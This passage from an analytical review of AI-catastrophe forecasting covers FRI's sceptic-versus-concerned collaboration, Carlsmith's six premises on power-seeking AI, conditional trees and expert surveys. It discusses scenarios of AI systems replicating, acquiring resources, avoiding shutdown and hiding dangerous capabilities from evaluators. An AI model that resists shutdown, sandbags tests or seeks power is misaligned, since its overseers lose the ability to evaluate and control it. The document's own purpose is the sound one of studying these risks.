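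| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| An evaluator finds that AI models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% |

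The crux with the highest value of information for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants probably saw such a change as a sign that new evidence had convinced people whose reasoning they trust, rather than as a reason simply to follow their colleagues. But the median sceptic would not change their estimate at all if alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, became much less worried. Even if the median superforecaster from the tournament came to put the risk at 5% or more, the median sceptic in this project would raise their own estimate only to 1%.

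The other cruxes differed because the groups had different doubts. Concerned participants already expected AI to become powerful enough to be dangerous, so they wanted to know whether anyone would find a way to control it. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem would have lowered their median forecast to 2%, but it would not have changed the median sceptic's forecast. Sceptics doubted that AI could kill everyone or would try to, so they cared more about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power.

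Some popular subjects of debate had no value as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not have changed their forecast if US economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required developers to test AI systems before release. The same was true of four peer-reviewed demonstrations of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. Several related questions did matter to participants, so the wording may have been at fault. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which contains the project's data and code, illustrates a worthless crux with a sceptic called Eve. She gave a 15% chance that AI would play a large part in cyberattacks under the question's criteria, and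 would have stayed at 3% on the ultimate question either way. (All participants' names are aliases.)

Participants sometimes disagreed about what an event would mean, even within the same group. One question asked whether, by 2070, world output would rise at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year. Vincent, in the concerned group, would have put the risk at 60% after a "yes" and 14% after a "no", reasoning that such growth would show that AI was very powerful. Stella, in the same group, would have put it at 1% after a "yes" and 20% after a "no". She had noticed that the question excluded output from AI outside human control, so a "yes" would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Across both groups, ten participants thought a "yes" would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four expected no change.

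### The best convergent crux

The most promising question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. FRI looked at all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In 49 of them, a version of this question was expected to remove more disagreement than any other crux that resolves by 2030. The next best question ranked first in only seven pairs.

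FRI illustrates the crux with the pair for whom its value of discrimination, the expected reduction in disagreement, was the median.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate question now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Probability of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Ultimate question after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Ultimate question after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

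Combining their two probabilities of a "yes" with the geometric mean of odds gives 22.17%. The expected gap is then

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. They seem to have calculated that percentage on their logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in points. By either calculation, the best convergent crux was expected to close only about one point of a 23-point gap.

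Blake's and Yael's forecasts converge in expectation because a "no" is more likely than a "yes" and would lower Yael's forecast toward Blake's. A "yes" would widen their gap by more than seven points, because Yael's forecast would rise sharply while Blake's would barely change.

As the theory predicts, the crux is more useful for resolving disagreement between people who disagree more about the crux itself. Flint, a sceptic who put the AI risk at 1.1%, saw only a 1% chance that the evaluators would make the finding. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, saw a 55% chance and would lower that risk forecast to about 24% if they did not make it. The crux was expected to remove 23% of the pair's disagreement on FRI's scale.

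The same formula explains why the question about alignment researchers was the most divergent crux. Riley gave a 20% chance that they would become much less worried, which would have halved Riley's forecast from 30% to 15%. The sceptic Claire gave this only a 1% chance and would not have changed her forecast either way. From Claire's point of view, the researchers would probably not become much less worried, and Riley's forecast would rise to 34%.

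Two participants would almost have swapped positions if the evaluators had found the dangerous capabilities. Kim, a sceptic, would have raised their risk estimate from 0.02% to 5%, fearing an undetectable AI "virus" that pursued a hidden goal. Ume, one of the most worried participants, would have lowered theirs from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that a misaligned system with these abilities would probably be too clever to reveal them in a test, so a model that did reveal them was more likely to be safe. Kim gave such a finding a 0.1% chance, and Ume gave it 6%.

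### How reliable the conditional forecasts were

People may not be good at predicting how they would react to an event. FRI asked in both its quick and longer formats whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's forecast without any disasters. In the longer version, one person answered 90% and another answered 6%.

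Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would not change their forecasts much, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project's eight weeks because of the political and public response to AI. They may have been reacting to something broader than the policies in the questions. Still, these changes suggest that calculations based on how people say they would react can miss what changes their minds.

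The rankings are also uncertain because each group had only eleven people. FRI repeatedly resampled its participants to see how much the rankings depended on chance, and the sceptics' best question ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples. Most of the sceptics' lower-ranked questions were indistinguishable from one another. FRI did not ask what people would believe if several surprising events happened together, so the cruxes might have explained more of the gap together than they did individually.

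### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on some longer-run questions. At one participant's suggestion, FRI asked about AI causing extinction, halving the world's population, or reducing average well-being below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The median sceptic gave a 70% chance that none of these would happen in the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 60%. The report bases on these forecasts its finding that sceptics put the chance of serious harm at 30% and concerned participants put it at 40%.

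| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| A severe outcome before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| A severe outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| A severe outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
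| No severe outcome in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6%, while their median for no severe outcome implies 30%, so the two groups' forecasts of a severe outcome are only roughly similar. The groups also differed in what they feared. For the period before 2100, the sceptics put most of their probability on AI making life much worse, for example through mass surveillance, while the concerned group worried much more about extinction.

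Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive this century explains almost none of the gap. If an existential catastrophe requires AI of the kind described in the first row, then dividing each group's final forecast by its probability of such AI gives a conditional risk of about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. The ratio between these figures is nearly the same as the ratio between the final forecasts. However, the survey had no question about when this century such AI would arrive, and an arrival in 2095 would leave far less time for a catastrophe than an arrival in 2035.

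The groups disagreed more about what would happen after AI became that capable. Their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 405 years apart, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected some important tasks to remain beyond AI for a long time, and saw self-driving cars as a precedent. They also expected robots to improve more slowly than software. Their median estimate of the chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The concerned group thought AI would speed up its own development and could act in the physical world through people and existing computer systems. Not everyone saw the displacement of humans as a bad outcome.

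The groups also disagreed when the question included catastrophes that some people would survive. When FRI asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

### Differences in outlook

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining disagreement is about more than AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that complicated predictions usually fail. Concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics applied this to the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would soon die out, while concerned participants applied it to the claim that humans would go on thriving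 alongside something more intelligent.

The report also says that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post dispute whether this is a general difference in outlook. One reader objects that nobody knows whether these participants reason the same way about other subjects, and that if they do not, they may be making an exception for a belief they are attached to. Another replies that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while someone who expects continuity can point to history. The concerned group might therefore rely on long arguments because its position requires them, rather than because it prefers such arguments in general.

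The project can't settle this because it covered only one subject. FRI proposes to study whether the same people differ in the same way in other debates, and whether trust in theoretical arguments correlates with forecasting accuracy.

A third reader goes further and says that if an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is an extremely strong sign that it is not good enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. The sceptics' resistance is some evidence against the argument, but superforecasters' record on short-range questions does not show how well they judge long theoretical arguments about the rest of the century.

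### Pooling 0.12% and 20%

The collaboration ended with two very different medians, so anyone who needs a single number has to combine them. Their arithmetic mean is about 10%. As odds, the medians are about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4. The square root of 832 × 4 is about 58, so the geometric mean of the odds is about 1 to 58, or 1.7%.

These results differ by a factor of six, although both methods give the groups equal weight. The arithmetic mean hardly depends on how small the lower forecast is. If the sceptics' median had been one in a million, the arithmetic mean would still have been 10%, while the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.05%.

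This sensitivity is a problem because participants found it hard to justify very small numbers. One sceptic admitted to choosing the number of zeros with "very little in the way of logic". The geometric mean of the odds for all 22 final forecasts is 1.2%. If the two sceptics who finished at one in a million had said one in ten thousand, it would be 1.8%.

The median of all 22 forecasts is 2.2%, halfway between the forecasts of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group. The median depends heavily on how many people FRI recruited for each side. Adding two participants with forecasts of 20% to the concerned group would have raised it to 5.7%.

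The debate gave no reason to prefer one of these answers, and there is no record of how accurate each pooling method is for AI catastrophes.

### What would resolve the cruxes

Most of the cruxes have deadlines in 2030, so in October 2026 it is too early to resolve them as "no". They could resolve as "yes" before then, but the criteria are often stricter than the short descriptions suggest.

The evaluator crux requires METR, or a project with similar goals, to conclude that leading models can make detailed plans for copying themselves without direct human help, gather the resources they need, and resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The evidence must come from real-world conditions or from tests that closely simulate them. If AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a company's computers, that might show that they could acquire resources, but evaluators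 would also have to conclude that they could copy themselves and survive an attempt to shut them down.

Avoiding shutdown may be the hardest requirement. Zoe, a concerned participant, pointed out that copies running on rented cloud computers leave records that investigators can trace, so a model would probably have to hack into other hardware. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post added that leading models run on specialised hardware, and that one of the criteria would take a team of human engineers to meet. Some sceptics worried instead that evaluators might declare a "yes" after a weak or artificial demonstration, and one said that safety organisations had strong incentives to do so.

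Other cruxes also have criteria that recent-sounding events could easily appear to meet.

| Crux | What a "yes" requires | What would fall short or be open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI system | Its developers try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million, after it does something such as hacking or manipulating people | A paused training run or a postponed release |
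| Warning shot | An AI system causes over 10,000 deaths or over $10 billion of damage within three days | A serious cyberattack below both thresholds |
| Required testing | The US government makes testing before deployment compulsory | A voluntary agreement with AI companies |
| New mathematics | An AI system is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize problem | Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad |

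Even a clear "yes" might not bring the groups' forecasts closer together. If developers shut down a power-seeking system, the concerned group's median would be 30% and the sceptics' 0.20%, a wider gap than at the end of the project. The mathematics question had no value of information for the median sceptic, and the testing question had none for the median participant in either group.

If evaluators find all three capabilities, FRI could check whether Ume lowers their forecast to 3% and Kim raises theirs to 5%, as they said they would.

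## Outcome trees applied to AI catastrophe

Participants in FRI's 2023 project each gave a single number for the risk of catastrophe and then considered cruxes mostly one at a time. Other researchers have divided the risk itself into parts, using trees that range from a chain of six premises to models of individual cyberattacks. These trees are useful for locating disagreements, but it is much harder to establish whether they make the overall probability more accurate.

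### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. The danger is that such systems will seek power in ways their developers did not intend, because power is useful for almost any goal.

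The report estimates the risk by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
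| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, perhaps over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's argument follows a single path through an outcome tree, so it leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit the premises. He defines an existential catastrophe as a drastic reduction in how well humanity's future could realistically go, which does not require extinction. His 5% is therefore not directly comparable with the forecasts of extinction by 2100 in FRI's tournament.

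Small changes in the premises have a large combined effect. Raising each probability by ten points, and the last to 100%, gives

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.127, or about 13%.

Lowering the probability of each premise by ten points gives a total of 1.6%, and raising each by ten points gives about eight times that. Yet few people could defend 65% over 55% or 75% for any of these premises. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, he got about 1% and 40%. He also says that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

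In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers cannot tell which ones he revised.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Twelve invited reviewers gave their own probabilities. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Six gave 2% or less and three gave 30% or more. The table shows the forecasts of four reviewers and the median forecasts of a group of superforecasters.

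| Premise | Original report | Daniel Kokotajlo | David Thorstad | David Wallace | Anonymous reviewer | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 77% | 75% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 3. Hard to align | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 30% | 80% | 58% |
| 4. Great damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 95% | 10% | 25% |
| 5. Loss of power | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 75% | 90% | 5% |
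| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | no answer | 70% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Kokotajlo and Thorstad differ by only two percentage points on whether such systems will be possible by 2070, but their overall estimates differ by a factor of about three million. Better forecasts of AI timelines could hardly reduce that gap. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that humanity could lose power permanently. Kokotajlo thought the world could miss out on a useful warning in many ways, and would probably respond badly if it got one.

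Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both put the risk at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070, but thought they would probably do great damage if misaligned. The anonymous reviewer expected the systems to arrive and expected people to correct the problem before it did great damage. Good evidence about timelines would therefore end their agreement. If both learned that the systems would definitely be possible by 2070, Wallace's figures would imply a risk of about 17%, treating the missing answer as certainty, while the anonymous reviewer's would imply only 2.5%.

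The superforecasters took part through Good Judgment, a forecasting company. They first forecast alone, then used a shared platform where they could question each other and revise their forecasts. Their median probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. For the last three premises, given the first three, the figures are 0.5% and 25%. The disagreement is almost entirely about what would happen after people had strong reasons to build systems that were hard to align.

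Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat but did not move far towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments mostly did not persuade him, and he was unsure how much their record on short-range questions should count. He also regarded the sixth premise as largely a matter of ethics, which is a good reason to treat it separately. Two people could agree on every event up to 2070 and still disagree about whether the result was a catastrophe, and a forecasting record would not settle that disagreement.

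Some of the spread may come from wording. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough probabilities of claims it described as imprecisely defined. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers, one for each of two readings of what it means for a system to understand power. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the systems in the first premise would be possible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. These answers are compatible because the definitions differ, but the gap is large for two descriptions of very capable AI.

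### Whether long chains push estimates down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, argues that someone can make almost any conclusion look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. He calls this common error the "multiple stage fallacy". Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar complaint in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), where he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number much too low.

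The bias arises partly because people do not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, a difficulty that affects any chain whose steps share causes. When forecasters reach Carlsmith's fifth premise, they must suppose that AI systems have already done enormous damage despite every attempt to prevent it. If that has happened, governments and companies are probably worse at controlling AI than forecasters would assume today.

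People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. An overall probability of 77% requires a geometric mean of nearly 96% across the six premises, while 5% requires only 61%. Someone who never gives a claim about the future more than 90% can't exceed 53% on a six-step chain.

Soares's other objection is to the shape of the tree. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe to happen, with Soares's, in which any one of several conditions could cause one. As with the earlier trees of seven harmful steps and seven safeguards, the choice of shape can make a catastrophe look very unlikely or more likely than not. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, similarly thought Carlsmith should have asked what it would take to reach a safe state instead of what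 it would take for a catastrophe to happen.

Carlsmith anticipated much of this criticism. He replies that some events do require several conditions, and that merging the steps can hide this. A possible bias in one method also does not show that another is better, since direct guesses have biases too. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He also rewrote both versions as arguments that humanity will avoid the catastrophe.

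These checks are weak, as he partly concedes. He had become used to the six premises before he wrote the shorter version, so he knew what total to expect. In the rewritten six-step version, each probability is 100% minus the original one. That version might reveal whether gloomy wording affected the estimates, but it keeps the structure that Soares objected to.

The reviews contain a little evidence for the charge. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall median. However, the product of medians can differ from the median of the individual forecasters' products, so this gap could appear even if every forecaster were consistent. Most other invited reviewers gave totals that match the product of their premise probabilities, which suggests that they multiplied instead of estimating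 the total separately.

A direct estimate is also not necessarily more accurate. Kokotajlo's 65% may show that the chain missed some of the danger, or that his general pessimism went beyond what he could defend step by step. The bias would not always lower the total, either. Partition dependence pulls each step towards 50%, so it would make the total too high for someone like Thorstad, who was willing to give a premise 0.1%. The charge is therefore most serious for people who believe nearly every premise is close to certain.

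### FRI's conditional trees

While Carlsmith chose the branches himself, McCaslin and colleagues asked other people which events would change their minds. Between May 2022 and October 2023, FRI interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then usually described a path of increasingly strong warning signs, such as one by 2030, another by 2050 and a third by 2070. They had to consider each sign at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier one had appeared. Most of the experts were already worried, with 13 of the 21 putting the risk above 10% and only one putting it below 1%.

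FRI's staff turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters from the 2023 project spent about a minute on each. FRI then chose 13 questions for a longer survey, including two popular ones from a forecasting platform for comparison, and asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each. It later added two questions from the interviews and eight more from forecasting platforms.

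Interview questions that resolve by 2030 had on average nine times the VOI of popular questions that resolve in the same period (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). VOI measures only expected changes in belief, so these figures do not show that the superforecasters were well calibrated or that the questions are good warning signs.

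The comparison is also biased towards the interview questions. FRI selected most of them because they had scored well in the one-minute round, and the same eight people then scored them again, whereas it selected the platform questions for their popularity. The ninefold advantage therefore does not apply to a typical question among the 75. One interview question that FRI picked at random from the low scorers, about AI systems buying goods on their own, did worse than most of the platform questions. The one-minute round was also an unreliable filter, since it eliminated the question that eventually came first, which asked whether AI would cause more than a million unintended deaths by 2050 without an effective response.

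One person had a large influence on the results. The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of something important, such as voting, their bank accounts or the internet. It achieved 3.6% of the maximum possible VOI on average, but 25% for a single superforecaster. This person put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, gave the event a 0.5% chance, and would have moved to 10% if it happened. Half of the person's total risk therefore lay on that one unlikely branch, because

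0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

Without that answer, the question's average would fall to about 0.5%, and the average for all seven interview questions for 2030 would fall from 1.2% to 0.8%, still well above the platform questions' 0.1%. That one answer therefore increases the interview questions' advantage but probably does not account for all of it.

The sceptical superforecasters and the worried experts preferred different questions. Eleven experts each rated a random selection of the 13 questions. Their top question was whether the world would still have no reliably aligned AGI by 2070, which scored 15% of the maximum among them and 0.4% among the superforecasters. The superforecasters cared more about whether small groups would soon be able to make a pathogen that could cause extinction, which the experts rated near the bottom. Only four to six experts rated each question, but FRI's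 2023 project found the same contrast between alignment and concrete harms, so the two groups are still likely to want different trees.

Only the superforecasters built a full tree. Seven of them took four yes-or-no questions about warning signs and estimated the probability of each of the sixteen combinations of answers, and the risk of extinction under each. The group's estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four warning signs appeared, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did.

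The superforecasters' average risk was 0.25% in the earlier survey, but the combined tree implied a starting level of 0.94%. Two people had raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five had not changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two may have reacted to events in the months between the surveys or to thinking through scenarios. But these two changes can raise the average of the seven people's own estimates to only about 0.8%. The rest of the increase seems to come from FRI averaging the probabilities and the conditional risks separately before multiplying them.

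Many participants also struggled to give consistent answers. Their first conditional forecasts often implied that extinction together with a warning sign was more likely than extinction alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The survey asked them to revise such answers, which made the forecasts consistent but could not show whether they were more accurate. FRI has also tried the method on baseball games, where forecasts could be checked against real outcomes, but the 2024 report does not give those results.

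### Trees for cyberattacks and epidemics

Trees for narrower harms have an advantage over trees for extinction because some of their branches concern events that happen regularly. In a 2025 pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues showed experts information from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks for AI models. They then asked for probabilities that could feed into a model of real attacks. A benchmark score measures only what an AI model can do in a test, so the experts had to judge how much a model with that score would help an attacker.

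In a larger project later that year, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of different kinds of attack. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. The estimates came from a Delphi panel and from language models playing the part of experts, and the researchers ran simulations to carry the uncertainty in these estimates through to the total risk.

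Like Carlsmith's chain, these models can go wrong if they treat related quantities, such as the number of attackers and their success rate, as independent. But researchers can check at least some of the estimates against records of attacks. This check is even more important for simulated experts than for human ones, because several copies of a language model may make the same mistake.

In 2025, FRI applied conditional forecasts to biological risk. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics, deliberate or accidental, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the median fell back to 0.4%.

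Most of the experts expected AI models to reach that level only after 2030. FRI then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had helped develop the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had apparently matched the top team by April 2025, a result it reported alongside the forecasts. On a simple reading, the condition now held, so the experts' estimate of the present risk should have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%.

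That reading may be too simple, because the experts gave their 1.5% when most of them thought the condition was years away. An expert who had assumed that only an extraordinary system could pass the test might decide it was easier than it looked after learning that a commercial model had passed. Another might conclude that AI was advancing faster than expected and go above 1.5%. To find out, researchers would have to tell the same experts the result and ask them again. This would also test whether people adopt the conditional forecasts they gave in advance, without waiting until 2030 as FRI's questions about extinction require.

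### Disagreement about the branches

Even careful conditional forecasts may miss what matters if the forecasters would have drawn different trees. Molly Hickman, who co-wrote FRI's conditional trees report, makes this objection in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay based on work with Rajashree Agrawal. She argues that people often disagree because they think in different "primitives", the basic concepts from which they build their picture of a subject. For example, one person may apply a single idea of how competent institutions are to every crisis, while another judges each crisis separately. Two questions about different crises would then be nearly redundant for the first person and equally important for the second.

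Published versions of the AI argument divide it into different claims. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much of the same ground as Carlsmith but notes that its claims are not identical to his premises. For example, it has a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A reader who considers this question decisive can account for it in Carlsmith's six premises only by adjusting several of them at once.

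Hickman proposes that each person draw a tree and then fill in the other person's. They can then see whether they disagree about a probability, how much a branch matters, or how two branches are related. She also treats inconsistency as useful. If someone starts at 10%, thinks about a related event, and finds that the new numbers imply 13%, thinking about the event has helped clarify what they believe.

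It is less clear that 13% is the better estimate, because considering the event may have reminded the person of a real danger or merely made catastrophe easier to imagine. Hickman's small trial at a forecasting conference in 2023 does not settle this, because its ratings measured expected changes of belief, as in FRI's study. Half of the participants wrote questions that might bear on a long-run question, such as what share of married couples in 2050 will be same-sex. The other half rated how informative these questions and others from a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 were, without knowing which were which. The model's questions rated higher on average, which suggests that language models could reduce the work the method requires.

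The objection is less damaging to some trees than to others. If a tree splits on whether an event happens, the two branches cover every possibility, so anyone can fill it in. A person who thinks the event is irrelevant can, in principle, show this by giving the same risk on both branches. But someone who expects catastrophe by a route outside Carlsmith's chain cannot express that view by changing its six probabilities.

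### Ignorance and ranges

Some critics think the problem lies in asking for a single probability at all. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, argues that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance and not from chance. He imagines a die with six faces, of which an observer has seen three. One has a star and two are blank. The observer could answer three different questions about the next roll:

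- Belief, the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because only one face is known to have one.
- Plausibility, what remains after subtracting the evidence against, is 4/6, because up to four faces could have one.
- A reasonable probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the faces seen so far.

Lohn would ask experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe, how strong it is against, and how much they do not know, with the three answers adding up to one. He calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against, which leaves ignorance out. Two people could therefore rate the evidence for a catastrophe equally but have very different probabilities.

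| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |

These probabilities match the opening medians of the two groups in FRI's 2023 project. The figures behind them are Lohn's illustration, since nobody asked the participants how much they didn't know. If those figures were right, the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much remains unknown. New arguments for concern would then not address what divides them.

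The example also shows that the single probability means little when the expert knows almost nothing. Lohn's formula in effect splits the unknown portion in the same ratio as the known evidence. If the concerned expert instead split it equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability would be 50% on the same evidence.

Ranges create difficulties of their own when researchers combine experts. Suppose that one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both treat the rest as ignorance, and their evidence is independent, their combined Belief is

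1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32.

If both experts treat the rest as evidence against a catastrophe, their combined Belief is only 0.03 or 0.042, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses for conflicting evidence. How the experts treat ignorance therefore changes the answer by a factor of about ten. Lohn recommends a different rule, which resembles averaging, for experts who have read the same papers.

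A defender of probabilities can reply that forecasters already have ways to express ignorance. They can give a distribution over probabilities, or report how their overall estimate changes under different assumptions, as Carlsmith did with his 1% and 40%. Governments also have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and a range from 0.05% to 99.9% does not help them. Such a range can hardly be wrong, so it cannot be well or badly calibrated in the usual sense.

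Lohn accepts much of this. He says that accuracy is not the main reason to move away from probability, that his measures could prove more or less accurate, and that policymakers should still ask for probabilities alongside them. His questions seem worthwhile as an addition. An expert who gives a premise 50% because the evidence is balanced should be harder to persuade to change the estimate than one who gives it 50% because there is hardly any evidence, and a tree that records only the 50% does not show this difference.

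### What a test of accuracy would require

No one has shown that a published tree for AI catastrophe makes forecasts more accurate. Carlsmith's premises cover the period to 2070, FRI's first questions about extinction resolve in 2030, and neither project compared people who used a tree with similar people who did not. The models of cyberattacks could provide a test much sooner. Researchers could randomly assign experts to forecast next year's attacks directly or through a tree, then score both groups against the same records. If the tree group were more accurate, that would support using trees for frequent harms, but it would be weaker evidence for using them to forecast a catastrophe whose branches have no record.

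Participants in such a test would need to agree on the final question, on what counts as a "yes" at every branch, and on a set of branches that covers every possibility without overlap. They would not need to agree on which branches matter, because they can express that disagreement in their conditional forecasts.

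## Surveys and public exchanges on AI timelines and risk

Most published forecasts about AI come from surveys, which experts answer alone, or from public arguments between experts. Neither is meant to make anyone's probabilities more accurate. But surveys show how much the answers depend on the question, and public exchanges show what opponents still disagree about when they choose the subject themselves.

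### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. Each survey asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 results, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports those for 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, and a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports them. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives each milestone a 50% chance.

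| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption should not explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do, not what employers will choose to use.

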